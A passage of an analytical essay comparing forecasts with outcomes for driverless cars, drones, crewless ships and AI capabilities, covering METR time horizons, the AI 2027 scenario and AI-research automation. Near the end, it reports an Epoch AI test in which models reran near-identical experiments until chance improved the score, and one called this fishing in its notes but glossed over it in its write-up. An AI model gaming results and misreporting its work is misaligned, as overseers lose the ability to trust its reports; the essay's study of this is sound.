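Much of the gap between the researchers' forecasts and the companies' arises because some researchers were forecasting a harder event. Eight of the researchers' 27 forecasts of market arrival were for Level 5 cars, which can drive anywhere, and the median for those was 13 years. The median was 5 years for Level 4 cars, which drive themselves within limits, and 4 years for forecasts that covered either level. Many of the companies were promising cars for particular cities or roads, so 4 or 5 years is the fairer comparison, and by that measure the researchers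 were hardly more cautious than the companies.

The two samples also differ in quality. Agrawal and colleagues searched the research literature systematically but looked for only a roughly representative set of company forecasts, because there were too many to collect them all. The 6-year median uses the early end of any range a researcher gave. The research sample was also not entirely neutral, because it included market-research firms, which sell forecasts.

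Researchers were even bolder about how fast the cars would spread. Most who forecast the cars' share of all vehicles put it at roughly 10% to 25% by 2030. The United States has more than 250 million cars, so even 10% would be over 25 million, and Waymo has a few thousand. There is almost no chance of reaching that number in the four years left. People outside the car companies evidently overstated adoption greatly.

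Zoox made the opposite mistake. In 2022 it said the technology needed for deployment was 20 to 30 years away, but less than four years later it was giving driverless rides in small areas of Las Vegas and San Francisco.

### What experts and the public expected

Underwood's *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems* (2014) surveyed 20 experts in three rounds using the Delphi method, in which panellists see a summary of everyone's answers and can then change their own. Most came from the car industry, so they weren't neutral, but they were answering a survey rather than addressing investors.

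The panel's median date for a car that could drive itself on highways and some city streets was 2025. A year after the panel's forecast, Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, said that self-driving cars would be available in pre-defined areas by 2020. Which forecast was right depends on the event used to judge them. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, so if that service counts, Fields was on time and the panel's date was five years too late. Underwood's question also required the car to use freeways, which passengers in California had to wait for until November 2025. By that standard, the panel was right and Fields was five years too early. Agrawal and colleagues treat Fields's forecast as one about private cars and count it as missed.

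The same experts forecast badly even when the question was limited to freeways. According to University of Michigan–Dearborn's *The road ahead*, more than half of them expected "fail-safe" freeway driving by 2020, meaning the car could stop itself safely if the driver didn't respond. Waymo's taxis began carrying passengers on California's freeways almost five years later. The panel had expected automated cars to master freeways well before city streets, but Waymo mastered city streets first.

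For full automation, the panel's median was 2030, with half of the answers between 2025 and 2035. Underwood put the same questions to 217 people at a conference on automated vehicles, a more mixed group with 31% from universities, 24% from the car industry and 9% from government. Their median was also 2030, but Underwood had shown them the panel's answers along with the questions, so the match is not independent support.

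The panel may have been drifting towards agreement. Its members answered "never" nine times across all the systems in the first round, and only once in the third. Underwood took this as growing confidence in the technology, but it could equally be that a few doubters did not want to remain outliers once they had seen what everyone else thought.

Members of the public are closer to being neutral forecasters, since few of them work for carmakers. In *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?*, Bazilinskyy, Kyriakidis and colleagues (2019) asked 18,970 people in 128 countries that question about their own country, using 15 online surveys between June 2014 and January 2019. The median answer was 2030. In March 2017 they also asked 38 students and staff at a technical university in the Netherlands, whose median answer was 2040.

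| Who answered | When | Event | Median date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 experts, mostly from the car industry | By 2014 | Self-driving on highways and some city streets | 2025 | About right for taxis |
| The same experts | By 2014 | Full automation on the market | 2030 | Not yet due |
| 217 conference attendees | 2014 | Full automation on the market | 2030 | Not yet due |
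| 18,970 members of the public | 2014–19 | Most cars fully automatic | 2030 | Not yet due, but almost certainly too early |
| 38 students and staff at a technical university | 2017 | Most cars fully automatic | 2040 | Not yet due, but probably too early |

The public's date is almost certainly too early because people keep their cars for a long time. Electronic stability control, which helps prevent skidding, went on sale in 1995 and took until 2015 to reach most registered cars in the United States. If a fully automatic car went on sale at the end of 2026 and spread as quickly, most cars would be automatic in about 2046. The public's median would then be 16 years too early and the university group's 6 years too early.

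So people with nothing to sell can also predict dates that are far too early. But the makers' publicity may still have influenced them, since respondents who had heard of Google's driverless car or Tesla's Autopilot gave earlier dates than those who hadn't. The difference could have other causes, because people in richer countries also gave earlier dates and have better roads for such cars. Some respondents may also have misunderstood the question, since most of the surveys didn't define full automation.

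Some people outside the industry were less hopeful in the mid-2010s, though their forecasts took some effort to find. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of 3,500 transport professionals in London, in which 10% expected Level 4 vehicles to be commonplace on British roads by 2030 and 30% thought they never would be. They also quote Steven Shladover, an American pioneer of automated driving research, who said in 2016 that cars able to drive in every situation would not be here until 2075.

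### A sceptic who sells robots

Rodney Brooks is an obvious candidate for a neutral forecaster because he doesn't make cars and wrote down his dates in advance. *My Dated Predictions*, published on January 1, 2018, said that people tend to underestimate how long adoption takes after a successful demonstration. In it, he promised to score his predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) wrote that he had seen the press and public treat things as imminent because they feared them, like the loss of truck-driving jobs, or wanted them, like safe roads.

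He keeps a list of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his scoring none has come true. His own predictions have done much better, partly because of how he worded them. In 17 of the 18 entries in his table on cars, he predicts only that something won't happen before a certain year or in his lifetime. A prediction like that can fail only if the event comes early, so someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" for every entry would also have beaten the executives.

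Brooks's 2032 date for a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points now looks too pessimistic. He conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date (Brooks, 2025). He created a new category, "hemming and hawing", rather than mark the prediction wrong. It covers technologies that seem to have arrived but still depend on people behind the scenes. His defence is that the companies had promised cars that needed no such help.

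Brooks hasn't applied that standard consistently. He also predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In mid-2026, he declared that prediction correct and said he would count services with remote operators, since even they were far from reaching 50 cities. If those services count, the 2032 prediction has failed. His forecast that even a restricted driverless taxi service would not start in a major city before 2021 is also doubtful, because Waymo's Phoenix service started almost three months before that date, though it ran in the suburbs.

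Brooks, a professional sceptic with no cars to sell, also expected some changes too soon. He predicted that electric cars wouldn't make up 30% of American car sales before 2027, and enthusiasts called him a pessimist. The prediction will hold, but the share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so he now calls his date wildly optimistic. He also predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and thinks this prediction is in "grave danger".

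Brooks also has commercial interests. He co-founded iRobot, whose cleaning robots are in millions of homes, and he describes his current company, which makes warehouse robots, as his sixth start-up. He contrasts those robots, which have no remote operators, with Waymo's cars. That distinction, which rescues his prediction about taxis, is therefore also a selling point for his products. He also complains that investors prefer untested ideas with enormous promised payoffs to tested ones that could support a steady business, and his own company would gain if investors favored the tested ones. None of this shows that his interests affected the dates he predicted, but it makes him a doubtful stand-in for a neutral forecaster.

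### Military forecasts from the 1990s

Some people have forecast autonomous machines quite accurately. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts of what armies would have by about 2020. The forecasts came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a defence scholar, a U.S. Army project and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored each forecast within their expertise from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The scores averaged 0.76 overall, 0.87 for forecasts about sensors, networks and other information technology, and 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection.

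The definition of success was lenient. A forecast counted as entirely true if a technologically developed country had a finished system that had passed its tests, or if somebody was selling one or using one experimentally. That standard is closer to demonstration than to use at scale. Most of the scientists gave the top rating to the forecasts that a tank or gun would operate unmanned and that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. Yet the Army missed Congress's goal of making a third of its ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. These results are compatible because one working robot is enough to satisfy a forecast but not the goal.

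Timing also mattered little in Kott and Perconti's scoring. They cite an earlier study by Fye and colleagues, which found that only 14% of technology forecasts made eleven or more years ahead succeeded. Fye's group counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1995 for 2020, that means between mid-2012 and mid-2027. A technology that arrived in 2005 would fail Fye's test but pass Kott and Perconti's.

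Several other choices affect the 0.76. Kott and Perconti deleted the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible if research goes well" became "will be available", which probably lowered the score. They didn't count technologies that nobody had predicted, and they scored the forecasts about two years before the deadline. Kott and Perconti ran the Army's research laboratory, which had a budget of over $1 billion a year, and they concluded that long-range forecasts are accurate enough to guide research spending. The study doesn't separate interested from neutral forecasters, so it can't measure the effect of advocacy. Its results do fit the Pentagon's missed targets, where forecasters judged the engineering better than the adoption.

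### Delivery drones and crewless ships

Delivery drones and crewless cargo ships are useful comparisons because neither has faced a campaign on the scale of those against autonomous weapons. People living under drone routes have complained about noise, and seafarers' unions have worried about jobs, but neither group did much to spread the makers' predicted dates. If makers' forecasts went wrong only when alarmed opponents amplified them, the dates for drones and ships should have been more accurate.

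In December 2013 Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that drones might be delivering the company's packages in four or five years. Amazon tested drone delivery with a few customers in England in 2016, but began its American service only in December 2022, in one town in California and one in Texas. Counting from the end of his range, the error is +4 years. Bezos was nearly right about the technology, since other companies were using it sooner. Zipline was dropping blood supplies to Rwandan clinics by parachute in 2016, and Google's sister company Wing opened a service to households in Canberra in 2019.

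The *Yara Birkeland* is a small electric container ship that the Norwegian fertiliser company Yara ordered to replace truck journeys from one of its factories. In 2017 Yara and its technology supplier, Kongsberg, planned to launch it with a crew in 2018, control it remotely in 2019 and sail it autonomously from 2020. It began commercial service in 2022 with a crew aboard and two more years of trials planned. Even if those trials had gone perfectly, crewless sailing would have begun more than three years late.

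Yara's case is informative because the company was a customer with its own cargo to move. A customer who believes a forecast that is too early may end up paying for trucks it had expected not to need. Yara wasn't neutral, since it got publicity and a government grant from the project, but it had less reason than a seller to exaggerate.

Rolls-Royce, which then made ship equipment, predicted in 2016 that a remote-controlled ship would be in commercial use by the end of the decade. In December 2018 it demonstrated a Finnish car ferry that made a crossing and docked by itself. It sold its commercial marine business to Kongsberg the next year. At the end of 2020, no crewless cargo ship was in regular service.

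These cases show that organised opponents aren't the only ones who forecast early dates. They don't show whether the three companies were exaggerating or simply wrong, because all three had both a stake in the project and an insider's view of it.

### Honest mistakes, lies and selection

The planning fallacy would make the companies' forecasts too early even if the companies were entirely honest. In an experiment that Buehler, Griffin and Ross published in 1994, university students predicted on average that they would finish their theses in 34 days, but they took 56. The same research found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take but not how long other people's would. This complicates the comparison test, because a maker forecasts its own project while a neutral forecaster forecasts somebody else's. The maker may therefore give an earlier date without any wish to mislead.

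Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, thinks honest error can't explain some forecasts. In 2002 he and two colleagues published a study of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Planners had underestimated the cost of almost nine in ten, and the final cost was 28% above the estimate on average. The researchers argued that honest mistakes should go in both directions and shrink as planners learn from them, but the estimates hadn't improved in 70 years. They concluded that planners were lying to get projects approved.

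Founders of robotaxi companies compete for money in much the same way, and their forecasts also erred in one direction. But road planners could look up what hundreds of earlier roads had cost, whereas nobody had built a driverless taxi service. The car industry also seems to have learned from its mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues note that Chris Urmson, who had earlier spoken of his son not needing a driving licence in 2019, said in 2019 only that there might be thousands of automated vehicles on the road by 2024. Waymo, the American leader, had 1,500 in May 2025, so he was probably about a year too early. When he made the 2019 forecast, he was running Aurora, a self-driving company, and had as much reason as ever to promise an early date, but experience had made him more cautious. That fits honest error better than deliberate exaggeration.

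Selection can also make forecasts too early, even if nobody lies and people are right on average. Suppose nine engineers expect driverless taxis in 2018, 2020, 2022 and so on up to 2034, and the taxis arrive in 2026. The average of the nine dates is 2026, so the group has no bias. Suppose also that only the three who expect the taxis by 2022 start companies. The founders' average date is 2020, six years too early. A journalist who quotes only the boldest founder will print 2018, eight years too early.

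The trade press may have done something like this to Underwood's survey. WardsAuto reported that people in the industry agreed that the era of automated vehicles would begin in 2020, although the panel's medians were 2025 for city streets and 2030 for full automation. But the early date came from Underwood himself. The article quotes him telling an audience that "2020 is the date for introduction of all these systems", though he may have meant only the freeway systems. An earlier WardsAuto article gave the experts' date for autonomous urban cars as 2025 and mentioned votes for both 2019 and 2030, so the press didn't always pick the earliest year.

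Neutral experts may also say "soon" to protect their reputations. Brooks thinks many fear being remembered as timid pessimists who got it wrong, so they go along with the prevailing excitement. This would bring neutral forecasts closer to the makers' dates and make advocacy look less important than it is.

The surveys are good evidence that people with no financial stake can also make forecasts that are much too early, but they can't show how much the makers' interests added to the error. The measured gap is at most 1.5 to 2.5 years, and much smaller for similar cars. It combines the effects of deliberate exaggeration, the planning fallacy and the selection of optimists as founders, and it excludes any influence the makers had on everyone else. Opponents are even harder to test because so few of them gave dates.

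Comparing one speaker's statements in two settings avoids some of these problems, because the speaker's temperament and knowledge stay the same. If a company's internal schedule listed 2025 in the same week that its chief executive announced 2020, neither optimism nor selection could easily explain the difference. Tesla's cautious letters to California's regulators come close to such a comparison, but the company's engineers and lawyers, rather than Elon Musk, dealt with the regulators, and they gave no later date to compare with his.

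## Do forecasts of AI capabilities show the same errors?

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems and many of the people who warn about those systems agree that far more powerful ones are close. Both groups attract the same suspicion as carmakers and campaigners, because they can gain from predicting an early date. Some forecasters belong to both groups. Anthropic, for example, sells AI models and argued in 2026 that the world needs a way to pause AI development, so predicting a short timetable helps it in either role.

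Recent AI forecasts that can now be checked show a different pattern from the carmakers' forecasts. The best-known forecast from an AI developer gave a date about a year too early, while forecasters with no evident stake predicted some achievements five to ten years later than they happened.

### Human-level AI, always twenty years off

Older predictions were much worse. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Machines still can't do many manual jobs, so his error is at least +41 years.

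Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third dated its arrival to 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when the prediction was made. Expert predictions were similar to non-expert predictions and to predictions that had already failed. They also tested whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it, and found no evidence of this.

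That history is a good reason to distrust any date for human-level AI, which few of the predictors defined in the same way. It is much weaker evidence about forecasts of narrower achievements a few months or years ahead, which are easier to score.

### Neutral forecasters who expected too little

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on AI and other possible sources of catastrophe. One question was when an AI would perform well enough to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters' median date was 2035, and they gave gold by 2025 a probability of 2.3%. The experts' median date was 2030, and they gave gold by 2025 a probability of 8.6%.

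Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, solving five of the six problems. The superforecasters' median forecast was about ten years too late, and the experts' was about five years too late.

One surprise is weak evidence, since events with a probability of 2.3% do sometimes happen. But the institute's 2025 follow-up covered three other AI benchmarks. Across all four, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts had given them 24.6%. The four results aren't independent, because the same burst of progress affected them all. The follow-up also found no clear link between people's accuracy and how much long-term danger they expected.

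Forecasters in an earlier contest also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasts of how AI would score on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%.

Even people who feared AI's success underestimated it. In 2022 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, compared their odds that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano said 8%. Yudkowsky, who wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI, said at least 16%. He was closer, but he still thought it probably wouldn't happen.

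Some sceptics thought that progress was about to stop. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has called for strict regulation of AI, published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, but he didn't say when this would happen. In 2024 he made predictions that can be checked. He said that the year would bring no great advance on GPT-4, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 would either disappoint or fail to appear. He was right about GPT-5, which didn't come out until August 2025. Yet Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that several measures of AI ability began to improve faster at about the time the first "reasoning" models came out in 2024. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer.

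Marcus fits the hypothesis that opponents' errors depend on what they fear. He worries mostly about companies deploying unreliable systems, and he expected too little of AI. But Bill Gates also told the German newspaper Handelsblatt in October 2023 that GPT technology seemed to have reached a plateau. Microsoft, which he co-founded, had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, so his interest should have made him more optimistic.

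### Ninety per cent of whose code?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most widely quoted forecast by an AI maker on March 10, 2025. In the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", which makes the deadline September 10, 2025. He said that in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code".

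He didn't say whose code he meant, and Fortune (2025) took him to mean everyone's. On that reading he was badly wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that AI was writing only about 20% to 40% of the code at most businesses outside Anthropic in January 2026. If the figure hasn't reached 90% since, the error is at least +1 year and still growing.

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, took the more charitable view that Amodei's forecast was about his own company. Seven months after the forecast, Redwood thought it had not come true, although Amodei, in a conversation with Salesforce's chief executive Marc Benioff, had given the impression that it had.

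Later figures from Anthropic support Redwood Research. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads the company's coding product, Claude Code, wrote that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated (Fortune, 2026). But Claude wrote just over 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's leaders put the total above 90%, counting scripts and experimental code. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic stated that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

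If the event is dated to September 2026, Amodei's error is +1 year. That is small compared with the carmakers' errors, but he was forecasting only six months ahead. The event took 18 months, three times as long as he predicted, whereas the driverless rides Sergey Brin predicted took eight years instead of five, or 1.6 times as long.

The numbers all come from a company that sells the product they describe. The last is the most credible, because a false statement in a securities filing can lead to lawsuits and fines, while a boast on social media usually carries no penalty. All of the numbers show an enormous change. Claude's share was in the low single digits in February 2025, a month before Amodei spoke, so anyone who dismissed him as a salesman and expected little change would have been much further off than he was.

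A 90% share of code is also a smaller achievement than it sounds. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the day writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing and talking to colleagues. If AI writes 90% of the code instantly, it saves 36% of the engineer's day, and output rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − 0.4 × 0.9) = 1.56

Amodei said in the same answer that engineers would still have to specify the design, though he expected AI to eventually take over those tasks too.

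The deadlines for his more ambitious forecasts haven't passed. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations, with 70% to 80% confidence, that within two to four years models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer. In January 2026 he said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineers' work, which puts the latest date at January 2027. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two.

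### Measuring AI by the length of a task

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, publishes the measure that many recent forecasts rely on. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the person's time, *t*. The curve can be written as

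P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where *k* describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The **time horizon**, *h*, is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures how hard a task is for people, and not how long the AI works.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models' horizon at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it was about an hour. They found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year. In January, METR (2026) had estimated that it had doubled about every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023.

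Most jobs need a model to succeed more than half the time. For 80% reliability, the formula gives a task length of *h* ÷ 4 if *k* is 1. A model with a 27-hour horizon would then be 80% reliable only on tasks shorter than seven hours.

The trend in METR's time horizons seems more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian also found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30, so a model needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon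 to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Forecasters have had trouble predicting this measure. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. After a model released in February reached about 12 hours, she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and raised her forecast to over 100 hours. By November her January forecast looked nearly right and the revised one much too high, though METR had changed its tasks and the year isn't over. Going from 27 to 100 hours takes about 1.9 doublings, so if the trend holds, even the higher forecast would be only seven months early.

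#### Does the measure describe real work?

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, thinks that forecasters have read far too much into METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares it with data that OpenAI and Google published on tasks their staff give to AI. Naam estimated that the time horizon for these tasks at 80% reliability was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

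The gap is smaller at 50% reliability. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. OpenAI's horizon for such work must therefore be roughly two to four hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Naam's ratios are larger partly because he requires higher reliability, which is harder to achieve on messy work. He also had to convert scores on a different index into task lengths, and some of the tasks that employees hand over may be impossible for anyone. Still, the companies' data are more persuasive because they weaken the companies' own sales pitch.

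METR's own tests show a similar weakness. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). The best model still reached "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

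### *AI 2027* and its moving dates

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes AI taking over all coding at a leading company in 2027 and becoming superintelligent, meaning far better than people at every mental task, later that year. In one of its two endings, humans go extinct. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have campaigned for slower development, so they are opponents with a reason to make the danger seem close.

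Lifland and Kokotajlo have also checked their own forecasts unusually closely. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared each numerical prediction with what had happened and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, or 16 months. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. The scenario was therefore too fast, but for its first year or so it was off by much less than the carmakers' forecasts.

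The forecast dates have moved in both directions. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo expected an "automated coder" in late 2029, well after its date in the scenario. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his date earlier, to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes in August.

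On November 10, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their timelines considerably. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. This is a system so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of anyone in the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

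The organisation moved its date to 2029 while the public was still reading a scenario set in 2027. A group that cared only about raising the alarm would be unlikely to do that, so its return to 2027 is harder to dismiss as a tactic. The 2027 date could still be wrong, and the new evidence for it is hard to check.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal information to estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, the AI Futures Project calculated a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (2 to the power of 0.8), which is five months ahead of the scenario. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top.

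Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Two weeks later the company sold shares to the public for the first time, and a report that its research was speeding up may have raised the price. The people raising the alarm now base their forecast on information from the company they are worried about. That is a better basis than the press announcements that Vinsel's critics repeated, because METR saw the evidence itself, although other people can't see it.

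### Can AI do the research?

Anthropic has also published an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company, which was about to sell shares, used its own models to produce the ratings behind this figure.

In 2025 OpenAI promised an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, reported that the company's measurements showed it had met this goal. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's own account, the forecast had no error. But two months later its agents still failed at more than half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, so the intern can't be very dependable. OpenAI's next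 target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Epoch AI tested whether AI can invent something, which is the harder part of the job. It gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, a strong existing method for training AI and asked them to develop a better one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that human researchers had published too recently for either model to know about.

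Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous count that ignored how much it slowed training. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 called this fishing in its working notes but barely mentioned it in its write-up. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, did better but still didn't match it.

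Epoch AI has less reason to exaggerate than Anthropic, though it isn't fully independent of AI companies, since OpenAI paid for one of its mathematics benchmarks. Its test is also limited because it compared the models with a single published success, which most human researchers would also fail to match with 3,000 chip-hours.

The two results can both be right. They concern different models and months, and Claude could lead a quarter of Anthropic's projects if people chose the problems and checked the answers, yet still be unable to take an idea from start to finish. Treating either result as the answer to a broader question could mislead listeners. "AI leads 26% of research" doesn't mean that Anthropic could do without 26% of its researchers, and a failure to invent one training method in October doesn't show that AI will still fail a year later.

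Results are similar for ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

### Why code came before cars

An AI that writes code can fail without serious consequences. Suppose an agent completes a task half the time and automatic tests show which attempts worked. If the company runs it three times and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one success is 87.5%. The same arithmetic makes three unreliable weapons useful to an army, but failed code does no harm if nobody uses it. A self-driving car can't rely on repeated attempts because it gets only one at each junction.

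Automatic checking also speeds up training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder where nobody can define success or where results take months to appear, as in choosing a research topic. Epoch AI warns that, for this reason, the acceleration it found may be limited to tasks that a computer can check.

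The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that AI adoption is slower than technical progress. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. Products spread only as fast as people and organisations change their habits, rules and workplaces. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange the machines and retrain the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades as well, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

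Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project replied later that year in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They pointed out that doctors, lawyers and programmers had begun using chatbots without waiting for their employers to reorganise. More importantly, a company that automates its own research doesn't need the rest of the economy to adopt anything, so its systems could improve very quickly while institutions such as hospitals were still writing their policies.

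The figures on code support part of each argument. Claude's share of Anthropic's main codebase went from almost nothing to over 80% in 15 months, so an eager organisation can change very quickly. At most other businesses the figure was 20% to 40% in January 2026, which shows a lag even in software, where installing the product takes minutes. But those businesses had started from about zero only three years earlier, whereas electronic stability control took twenty years to reach most American cars. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption lags behind capability, but "decades" may be much too long for work that people do on a computer.

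Physical machines face all the delays of software, plus the costs and permits that slowed driverless taxis. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament who underestimated AI were too optimistic about green hydrogen, a fuel that depends on factories and power stations. Its price stayed well above their forecasts.

### Which lessons carry over?

The table shows scores for the forecasts with a clear date or number. Deadlines and minimum errors follow the same rules as for the carmakers' forecasts, except that the tournament's errors are approximate.

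| Forecaster | Event | Date forecast | Outcome | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a person can | 1985 | Not reached | At least +41 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold | 2035 | July 2025 | About −10 |
| Experts, 2022 | Olympiad gold | 2030 | July 2025 | About −5 |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI writes 90% of code at Anthropic | September 2025 | September 2026 | +1 |
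| Amodei, 2025, as the press read him | AI writes 90% of all code | September 2025 | 20–40% at most other firms in January 2026 | At least +1, if still not reached |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measure | 0 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI takes over coding and becomes superintelligent | 2027 | Progress at about 75% of the forecast pace | Not yet due |

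Forecasts of AI capabilities need to specify the predicted event just as much as forecasts of self-driving cars do. The phrase "the code" caused the same confusion as "self-driving", and a 27-hour horizon on tidy tasks is as easy to misread as a demonstration drive. In both fields, a system can perform well and still not be dependable in service, as OpenAI's figures show for AI. Developers in both fields also tend to rate their own systems generously.

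The twelve forecasts about self-driving cars were early by an average of at least 4.2 years, but the same correction would have been misleading for code. Adding 4.2 years to Amodei's deadline for AI to write 90% of Anthropic's code gives late 2029, which is three years too late. Assuming that everything takes twice as long as its maker promises works better, giving March 2026, which is six months too early.

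The advice to trust people with nothing to sell would have been more misleading. Members of the public and researchers were too optimistic about self-driving cars, but the superforecasters were far too pessimistic about mathematics. They had no reason to exaggerate because they were independent, but for the same reason they may not have known what the laboratories knew. AI companies can see their next model months before anyone else, while a carmaker's private knowledge of its prototype was little help in predicting how it would handle construction zones and traffic lights that were out.

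Autonomous weapons fall somewhere between the two. An army needs factories to make drones, but Ukraine and Russia already make them by the million, and turning a drone that a person flies into one that picks its own target is mostly a matter of software. A forecaster who relied on the slow history of robotaxis could underestimate how fast an army can install an update on drones it already owns.

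## How should a reader allow for the interest behind a forecast?

A reader usually can't tell whether a speaker is sincere, but can check a forecast without knowing. The procedure has six steps:

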